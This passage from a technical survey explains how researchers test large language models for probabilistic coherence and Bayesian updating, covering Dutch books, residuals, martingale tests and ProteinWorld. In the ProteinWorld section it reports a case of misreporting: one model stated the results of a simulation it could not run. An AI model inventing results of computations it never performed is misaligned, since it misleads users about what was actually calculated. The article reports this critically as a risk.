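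Such conflicts matter to anyone who builds software that uses a model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that acts when a probability passes a threshold. If the model is incoherent, the action may depend on whether the question is phrased positively or negatively.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) use the example of someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, but both are wrong because each should be 50%.

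### Dutch books

The classic argument for coherence uses betting. Assume that a model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. Suppose it gives the Reds a 0.6 chance of winning a match against the Blues, and the Blues a 0.5 chance. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.10, and because at most one team can win, the model loses at least $0.10.

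| Result | Model pays | Model receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds win | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Blues win | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | $1.10 | $0.00 | −$1.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets, like this one, that loses money whatever happens. Probabilities that are too low are just as exploitable. If one of the teams has to win and the model gives them 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the model for $0.90 and collects $1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events, across separate conversations and within a single one.

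Incoherence also makes a model's forecasts less accurate, which matters even if the model never bets. Suppose we replace the earlier forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.55 and 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the Reds win and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the Blues win, and it falls by more if they draw. This follows from a general theorem about proper scoring rules: for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens. We can't work out the true probabilities from the theorem, though, and the Reds' real chance of winning might be 60% or 20%.

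### Separate questions about pairs of events

Zhu and Griffiths ran one of the early tests of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather on a random day in England and half about politics and society. The models had to answer with a number and nothing else. The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

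$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the first, averaged close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term were too high, and those with two extra were higher still. People's judgements follow the same pattern.

This pattern would appear if a model's answers were pulled towards 0.5. Suppose a model starts from coherent probabilities of 0.5 for a rainy day, 0.2 for a cold day without rain, and 0.7 for a day that is rainy or cold. If it multiplies each by 0.8 and adds 0.1, it reports 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. *Z*₃ is then 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 instead of zero, because two terms add the extra 0.1 and only one subtracts it. In *Z*₁ the extra amounts cancel. Zhu and Griffiths favour this kind of explanation over random noise, though they acknowledge that the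 models' answers fit both.

Because of the cancellation, some checks are nearly worthless by themselves. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the first check perfectly. The larger models had sums closer to zero, but none was coherent.

Those models are now very old, and newer ones do much better on the simplest relation. Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to 1 almost perfectly. Their own experiment suggests that such a result is weak evidence of broader consistency. They gave Jev, the service that returns probabilities instead of text, 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applied. The sum of the probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But when they asked about the three labels in separate questions, the probabilities summed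 to 1.14. Jev's probability for each single label was about 0.047 too high, and this error is added once in a pair but three times in a set of three.

The same study gives another reason for caution about next-token probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model tested with its reasoning mode off, the average miss on the pairs was 0.293 with next-token probabilities and 0.122 with stated ones. The model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when its answers were taken from next-token probabilities. With stated probabilities, it more often erred the other way, answering "yes" to both. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the evaluator gets the probability from the model.

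### Inferring a fact before using it

In all these tests, the question names every relevant event. A doctor or an analyst often has to reason about an unstated intermediate fact, such as whether a source is reliable. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tests whether seven models from 2026 obey the law of total probability when they have to infer such a fact from records.

One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three sources have reported on it, each with a record of past reports. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55% of the time. The text doesn't specify which kind the *Vigoum Gazette* is, so a model has to infer that from the *Gazette*'s record.

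Potash asks for each probability in a separate call, so that no answer can influence another. One call asks for *P(X)*, the probability that the plant will close. Two ask for *P(z)*, the probability that the *Gazette* is careful, and the probability that it is careless. The other two ask for the probability of closure if a reliable check had shown the newspaper to be careful, *P(X | z)*, or careless. Together, these last four answers imply a value for *P(X)*.

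For simple numbers, suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance that the newspaper is careful, a 0.8 chance of closure if it is, and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. The implied probability of closure is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, there is a gap. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and calls it the residual:

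$$r = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} = 0.847 - 0.405 \approx 0.44$$

On the log-odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so the calculation treats anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

The conflict between 0.70 and 0.60 also allows a Dutch book, but it takes four tickets. The model buys a $1 ticket on closure for $0.70. It sells a second $1 ticket on closure for $0.80, which it must refund if the newspaper is careless, and a third for $0.30, which it must refund if the newspaper is careful. Finally, it sells a ticket for $0.30 that pays $0.50 if the newspaper is careful. The model has now taken in $1.40 and spent $0.70, so it is $0.70 ahead. The table shows what the model then receives or pays on each ticket.

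| Newspaper | Plant | Ticket bought | $0.80 ticket sold | $0.30 ticket on closure sold | Ticket on newspaper sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | closes | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.80 |
| Careful | stays open | 0 | 0 | −$0.30 | −$0.50 | −$0.80 |
| Careless | closes | +$1.00 | −$0.80 | −$1.00 | 0 | −$0.80 |
| Careless | stays open | 0 | −$0.80 | 0 | 0 | −$0.80 |

The model loses $0.10 in every case, which is exactly the difference between its direct answer and the implied one.

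### Separating unstable answers from inconsistent ones

A residual of 0.44 might be due to the wording. The model might have answered 0.55 if the question had been phrased slightly differently, in which case its answers are unstable but not biased in either direction. Potash therefore asks every question for 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the residual has the same sign in all three, the model's judgements really do conflict.

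Two made-up items show how the calculation works.

| Item | Residuals in three wordings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, −0.4, −0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The average variance is 0.11, and its square root, 0.33, is the rewording noise. To estimate the persistent part, we average the squares of the two averages, (0² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.08. Some noise remains in an average of only three values, with a variance of 0.11/3, so we subtract that and take the square root:

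$$\sqrt{0.08 - 0.11/3} \approx 0.21$$

Nearly all the persistent incoherence comes from item B. Averaging over more wordings would reduce the noise in item A but not remove the conflict in item B.

### Results for seven models

Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives results, in log-odds, for the 90 of their 95 shared items that tested the law of total probability. The persistent figure is a root mean square calculated from the reworded items, so a few large conflicts can raise it above the mean residual.

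| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
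| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The best two models are quite coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its implied ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference between the best two could be due to chance, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

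Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but Potash concludes that GLM is mostly unstable while Gemini's judgements are inconsistent. The estimates fit this conclusion, but their intervals overlap a good deal. The persistent figures are based on 57 items, and I expect some of them would change in a larger study.

For most models the persistent part varied from item to item, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it. The small overall biases also differed in direction, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be higher than the implied ones and Gemini's tending to be lower.

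### Where the conflicts appear

No model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the synthetic items that state every probability. There were only ten such items, but the result fits the high scores of current models on textbook exercises, because a model that calculates every quantity correctly must give answers that agree with one another.

Half of the remaining synthetic items describe a machine with one of three faults, using words such as "usually" to indicate how common each fault and symptom is. A model has to turn these words into numbers, and it might choose different numbers in different calls. Six of the seven models still stayed between 0.04 and 0.11, while GLM was much worse, at 0.28.

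The largest conflicts came from multi-step items based on claims from a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so that models couldn't rely on memory. One claim is that a certain publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, whose books cover certain subjects. The claim is true only if all its parts are, and sources of varying reliability have reported on the parts. Mean residuals ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku when the text described that reliability in words, and from 0.01 to 0.38 when it gave all the numbers. So at least the weaker models can give incoherent answers to a fully specified problem if it is complicated enough.

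The remaining five items are about the effects of interventions. In one, a lab has 300 batteries from two production lines and has charged some slowly and some fast. The question is how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. About 79% of slowly charged batteries from the older line kept their capacity, compared with about 39% from the newer line. The older line made 54% of all the batteries, so the answer is 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 0.605. DeepSeek gave all these component figures correctly in separate calls, but its direct answer was 0.6735. That is the success rate among the batteries the lab actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line. GLM made the same kind of mistake with fast charging. These were the only two notable conflicts on the intervention items, and an evaluator could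 have spotted both without knowing the right answer.

### Incoherence as a warning of error

Coherence checks might therefore help find answers that are likely to be wrong. Potash could test this because every item also had an exact answer. Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with residuals of at most 0.1, but the two most coherent models had only two and four answers with residuals above 0.5.

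Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because if a direct answer and an implied answer are 0.44 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.44, and at least one of them must be off by 0.22 or more. The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two conflicted badly, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Replacing every direct answer with the implied one would have made Gemini slightly more accurate and Haiku less accurate.

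Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent probabilities. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many other ways. A fairer comparison is between one model's answers to the same question in its three wordings. In that comparison, the correlations between reasoning length and coherence ranged from −0.08 to +0.13 and could all be due to chance. Reasoning may still help coherence, since every model in the study did at least some of it and none could serve as a baseline.

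### When the incoherent answer is the better one

An evaluator can check for consistency with Bayes' rule in the same way. The model states a prior, the likelihoods of some evidence, and a posterior, and the evaluator compares that posterior with the one implied by the prior and likelihoods. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, call the deviation from the Bayesian update the "information processing gap". They compared several ways for models to take in evidence and found that some came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic.

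Surprisingly, the heuristic updates often did better on the task at hand than exact Bayesian ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. An example makes it clear how that could happen. Suppose a model states a prior of 0.3 for a disease and says that a symptom occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. Its figures imply a posterior of

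$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

But the model's answer is 0.50. If the symptom actually occurs in 40% of people without the disease, the correct posterior is 0.27/0.55, or 0.49. The incoherent answer is then almost right, and replacing it with the value implied by the model's own stated figures would make it less accurate.

Something similar may explain a result in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026). Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, and nearly always answered exactly 0% for nurses. If no nurses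 perform surgery, Bayes' rule implies that the person who operated is certain to be the doctor.

When Claude stated the 0% first, it gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 conversations. When it gave the posterior first, its median answer was 95%. The 95% conflicts with the 0% but may be more sensible, because a model may write "0%" for something that is only very rare. The order effect also shows why an evaluator should ask for each probability in a separate conversation, since a model can otherwise make its answers agree by working from what it has already written.

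### Adding up the parts of a population

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, apply the law of total probability to groups of people. They split a population into two groups, split each of those in two, and so on. A model estimates the answer for each group, and the researchers combine the estimates, weighted by group size, into a figure for the whole population. If the model were coherent, this figure would match its direct estimate for the whole population, however finely they divided it.

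Suppose a model estimates that 50% of adults support a policy. It also estimates support separately for younger adults, at 70%, and older adults, at 40%. If 40% of adults are in the younger group, these estimates imply a total of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%, or 52%, which is close to the direct estimate. Splitting the groups further by income might change the implied total to 58%.

The researchers found widespread violations in frontier models across several kinds of problem. When they asked models to answer as people of particular backgrounds, estimates built up from smaller groups were often closer to human survey data than direct estimates of the whole. They call this pattern the "macro fallacy" and conclude that models contain information about the smaller groups that they don't use when estimating the whole.

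Averaging could account for some of it, because averaging many estimates tends to cancel their errors. If a model's estimates for eight equal groups are each off by about 8 points in random directions, their average will be off by only about 3 points. A useful comparison would be to average the model's answers to eight rewordings of the direct question, which would also tend to cancel errors but would include no information about groups.

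The result also seems to conflict with Potash's finding that the implied probability was closer to the truth in fewer than half of cases for every model, but the tasks are quite different. Potash's models had to infer the chance that a source was careful, and a mistake there makes the implied total wrong even if every other answer is right. In a survey population, the group sizes are usually easy to find, so the model has to estimate only the groups' answers. Whether to rely on a model's estimates of the parts or its estimate of the whole probably depends on which it estimates better.

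### Coherent and wrong

A model can pass every test of this kind without using any information about the case. Li, He and Li describe a system that gives every label in the three-label items a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, regardless of the text. This system satisfies all their checks.

More realistic mistakes can be just as consistent. In the mammogram problem, suppose a model puts the share of women with breast cancer at 10% instead of the correct 1%. With the correct figures for the test, it calculates that 17.1% of women test positive and that 53% of those have cancer. Its answers agree with one another, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it, but its posterior is almost six times too high. The probability axioms don't limit how far a prior can be from the facts. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) describes coherence as an internal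 constraint on beliefs and argues that other constraints have to come from outside, for example from the frequencies of related cases.

The exact answers in *Latent Coherence* give some idea of the size of this problem. Even when a model's direct and implied answers agreed to within 0.1, its direct answer was off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of that error is unavoidable on items that use words instead of numbers because, as in QUITE, a model may interpret a word such as "usually" differently from the program that generated the item.

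## How models revise probabilities as evidence arrives

A doctor often gets test results over several days, and each result should change the estimated probability of a diagnosis by a definite amount. A model that handles one result well may still go wrong over a long series, because each update starts from the previous estimate.

### Two positive tests in a row

In the mammogram problem, a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 1% to 9.2%. Suppose the woman then has a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and it is positive too. The first posterior is now the prior:

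$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.092}{0.90 \times 0.092 + 0.09 \times 0.908} \approx 0.50$$

Both steps are shorter with odds. A positive result is ten times as likely with cancer as without it, so each positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. The odds go from 1:99 to 10:99 and then to 100:99, which is a probability of about 50%. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the same results should lead to the same probability in whatever order they arrive.

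Mistakes carry forward in the same way. A model that answers 20% after the first test and then updates perfectly will reach 71% after the second. A model that reacts too weakly every time falls further behind with each result. If it triples the odds when it should multiply them by ten, it reaches 8% after two positive results instead of 50%, and 21% after three instead of 91%. The worst mistake is an estimate of 0%, because no later evidence can raise it.

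*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured next-token probabilities in models with up to about 15 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. One item compares the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as someone's favourite author, before and after the person mentions a liking for social observers. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them updated too little. For the largest, a version of Qwen 2.5, the slope of actual against expected change in log-odds was 0.48, so when its own likelihoods implied a tenfold change in the odds, the actual change was typically about threefold.

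### The martingale test

Researchers have debated whether in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training, is a form of Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information.

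A coin with an unknown bias is the simplest case. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After 7 heads in 10 tosses this is 8/12, or 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13 and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The forecaster expects a head two-thirds of the time, so the average of the next estimate is

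$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

which is the present estimate. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The estimate will move, but the forecaster can't know in advance which way, because anyone who expected it to rise should have raised it already.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters in practice with a drug trial of 100 patients, half of whom have reported results. The company has a model invent outcomes for the other 50 and uses those outcomes to decide whether to stop the trial early. Invented outcomes contain no new information, so on average the model's prediction for patient 100 should match its prediction for patient 51.

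In the coin version of the test, models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 saw 50 outcomes and generated many continuations. When the continuations were 25 outcomes long, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, although GPT-4 often didn't. At 100 outcomes, more models fell outside it. In an experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were sentences about symptoms and disease.

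Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They are right that it is not exact Bayesian inference, but their test is very demanding. A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each step has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 steps, which is partly why they kept the continuations short. The test also depends on sampling, and models are bad at imitating random draws even when they can describe the distribution. Passing the test also proves little, because a model that gives heads a 50% chance whatever it sees satisfies the martingale property.

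The drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five from separate conversations removed most of the shift.

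### Biased coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with the exact posterior in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* and reached a more favourable conclusion. The small open models they tested all favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model was instruction-tuned. Models without instruction tuning mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Adding example flips to the prompt worked better, and three were enough to clearly improve the predictions, though even 100 didn't fully correct them.

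To follow the updates step by step, the researchers used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes that chance is constant, fitted the models' predictions poorly. A version that gives older flips less weight fitted much better. It multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so with γ = 1 all flips keep their full weight. Once the counts settle, the estimate is effectively based on about 1/(1 − γ) flips.

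| Model | γ without instruction tuning | Memory, in flips | γ with instruction tuning | Memory, in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors. The discount seems more than slight, because a memory of 1.9 flips means that each new flip moves the estimate more than halfway towards the latest outcome. For a Bayesian who believes the coin is fixed, the hundredth flip moves the estimate only about 1% of the way. But this coin did change, and a learner who suspected that would be right to discount old flips. We can't tell from this sequence whether the discounting reflects poor memory or a reasonable guess that the coin had changed.

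In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) kept the coin's bias fixed and showed seven open models one flip per turn. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, and the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. But the researchers asked each model to predict the next flip and used its next-token probability of heads as its estimate. The larger models' apparent overreaction may therefore be good prediction by Wagner and Abend's argument, because a good predictor always names the more likely side.

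### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

How much a new observation should change a learner's estimate depends on how many observations the learner has already seen. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50%. After one more head, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters hold their probability estimates. They gave each model some evidence about a coin, added flips with a different share of heads, and recorded how far its estimate moved. If 16 new flips move the estimate a fifth of the way towards the new share, the model gave the old evidence the weight of about 64 flips, compared with only 16 if they move it halfway.

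A list of 64 coin flips and a sentence giving the number of heads and tails contain the same evidence, so a model should weight each as 64 flips. The nine models weighted the list as 20 to 53 flips and the sentence as 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the models weighted both forms as 58 to 67 flips. Their answers then followed the written count even when it was wrong. Li and colleagues infer that the models retain an answer but not the evidence for it, and have to work out its weight again from the text. If so, reasoning mode should help a great deal with longer series of updates.

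### Forecasts in separate conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal test this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the October 2026 study that looks for Dutch books, or sets of bets that exploit incoherent probabilities. They begin with coherence because a set of numbers that breaks the rules of probability can't be a posterior at all. They put 30 scenarios, based on questions about real future events, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Ten scenarios test each of three rules:

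| Rule | Example from separate conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50%. Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
| A narrower event is no more likely than a broader one | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 in 2026: 80%. It closes below $140: 90% |
| Two wordings of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3%. A death toll of four figures: 10% |

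When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules in more than 50% of scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

The first figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues count every deviation, however small, and they sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might have given 30% and 35% to the same question asked twice. The second figure understates the problem, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%. Filbry and colleagues consider coherence within one conversation sufficient for their remaining tests, in which the model receives all the evidence and returns a whole distribution in one reply. That is fair, but anyone who asks related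 questions in separate conversations still can't rely on the answers to agree.

### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

The main experiments use two tasks with opposite strengths. In Twenty Questions, the model has to identify one of 40 animals from yes-or-no answers. The full list of possible animals is open-ended, so the model keeps a changing list of candidates and rates how well each fits all the answers so far. The researchers get the likelihoods from the model itself, by asking it separately how likely each answer would be for each animal, and combine them using Bayes' rule. This measures only whether the model's ratings follow from its own judgments, so a model with mistaken beliefs about animals could still score perfectly.

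ProteinWorld has an exact posterior that doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. A program generates a set of proteins, their hidden attributes and some laboratory experiments, all with made-up names, so knowledge of real proteins can't help. The prompt gives the prior and every probability distribution. The main test uses five worlds, each with eight proteins, eight attributes and six experiments. Each protein in each world is the right answer once, which makes 40 runs.

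In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the attribute has a normal distribution for each protein. The likelihood of a measurement *y* is then the height of the normal curve with that protein's mean μ and variance σ²:

$$p(y \mid \text{protein}) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In a published example, four proteins are equally likely before a "Helix-Torsion Index" of −1.466 is measured. The last column gives Gemma 4 31B's answer with reasoning mode off.

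| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Exact posterior | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Because the proteins have equal priors, each one's posterior is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, which gives Xylocorein 0.354/0.366, or about 0.97. Gemma 4 ranked the proteins correctly but gave the runner-up more than ten times its correct probability. The KL divergence of its answer from the exact posterior is about 0.32 nats. After a second experiment, the exact method would multiply each posterior in the table by its new likelihood and divide by the sum of those products.

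Filbry and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with the exact posterior for the evidence the model saw, which isolates errors in updating. They also compare the model with an ideal agent that plays its own game, choosing the most informative experiment according to its own correct beliefs. The difference between the probabilities that the model and the ideal agent give to the right answer measures the practical effect of the model's errors, including the less useful experiments it chooses because of wrong beliefs.

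### Immediate answers and reasoning mode

The study tested five open models with reasoning mode off or absent, including Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, and the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In both tasks, all five models' probabilities were far from the exact posterior after only a few observations. By the end, each model gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent did. The weaker models' final accuracy in Twenty Questions fell almost to zero.

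These figures come from a harsh condition in which the models had to write the final probabilities immediately, without any intermediate working. Few people could evaluate eight normal curves that way. The more useful result comes from turning on reasoning in the three models that allow it, since this changes nothing else about them.

In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the KL divergence then dropped almost to zero and stayed there however many experiments the model had seen. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout and got the exact posterior in the example above. Results on Twenty Questions also improved, but less completely, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. In the ProteinWorld transcripts that the researchers inspected, the models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and the remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or answers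 cut short by the token limit. The models often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct result.

BED-LLM, a system for playing Twenty Questions that was built around older models, asks the model only for the likelihood of single answers and does all the probability updating itself. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with a plain prompt asking the model to do everything in reasoning mode. The plain prompt did about as well, so the additional software no longer offered much benefit on this task.

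### Likelihoods without a formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another through nonlinear functions such as squares, and each experiment gives a noisy reading of several attributes together. The likelihood of a result is an average over every possible combination of attributes, and there is no formula for it. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws many random sets of attributes for each protein, computes how likely the observed result is under each set, and averages those likelihoods.

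Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no tools, described the structure correctly, noted that the average had no exact solution, and named Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. It then reported the output of a simulation it could not run. When told not to simulate, it replaced the distributions with rough arguments about signs and averages, and ruled out two proteins altogether. The table shows one published case, after two experiments.

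| Protein | Exact method (simulated) | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

The fourth column has the worst score, even though it did not come from an invented simulation. It assigns zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities total 42%, and its score is finite only because the evaluators replace each zero with one in a million. In a real investigation, no later experiment could have raised those two probabilities above zero.

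With access to Python, the same model wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, sampling each one after the proteins it depended on. Its answer differed from the reference only by sampling error. Across the hard runs, code execution brought both the KL divergence and the gap to the ideal agent close to zero.

The comparison with and without code tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the gain may differ for other models. Not every model invented output. In the same situation, Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and immediately used a numerical approximation.

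### Whether a calculation in code is the model's own reasoning

There is a good case for giving Gemini credit, since we credit a statistician who writes a simulation with understanding the problem, even though a computer draws the samples. Gemini had to decide that simulation was necessary, sample the attributes in the right order, and convert each experiment into a likelihood, while the computer supplied random numbers and arithmetic. This is more than GPT-4 did on BLInD when it translated sentences into ProbLog, a language that then handled all the probability theory. It is closer to the BLInD condition in which the model wrote its own simulation.

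The case against counting the tool-assisted answer as the model's own reasoning rests on its answer without the tool. The same model, with the same grasp of the method, gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Knowing that Python could have corrected this answer would not have helped a user who received it. If "the model's own reasoning" means what the model can do with text alone, then the model fails the hard version of ProteinWorld. A million random draws are far more than a model can trace step by step, although models can follow some programs without running them. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that four reasoning models predicted the results of short programs with 85% to 98% accuracy.

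The code is good evidence that a model understands how the evidence bears on the hypotheses, but it isn't evidence about the probabilities the model states without running code, which are the ones most users see. The practical danger is that a model may not distinguish between running code and not running it, as Gemini's invented simulation shows.

Correct updates also don't show how a model produces them internally. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on an ideal Bayesian agent's recommendations. They could read approximate posteriors from the model's internal states, and altering those states changed its recommendations to some extent.

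### Updating when nobody supplies the likelihoods

ProteinWorld gives the model the prior, the spread of every attribute and the noise in every experiment. It tests whether the model can draw inferences from those quantities, but not whether it can judge how common a protein is or how far to trust a measurement. In the mammogram example, this would be like giving the model the factor of ten and testing only whether it multiplies the odds correctly.

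Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five frontier models without that help. The models chose batches of experiments from seven real datasets, covering subjects such as protein engineering and catalysis, and saw the measured results. Such data have no exact posterior, so the researchers used the martingale property instead. If high beliefs tend to fall at the next step and low ones tend to rise, the model is overreacting to new data. If high beliefs tend to rise further, the model is entrenched, the pattern that *Martingale Score* (2025) was designed to detect.

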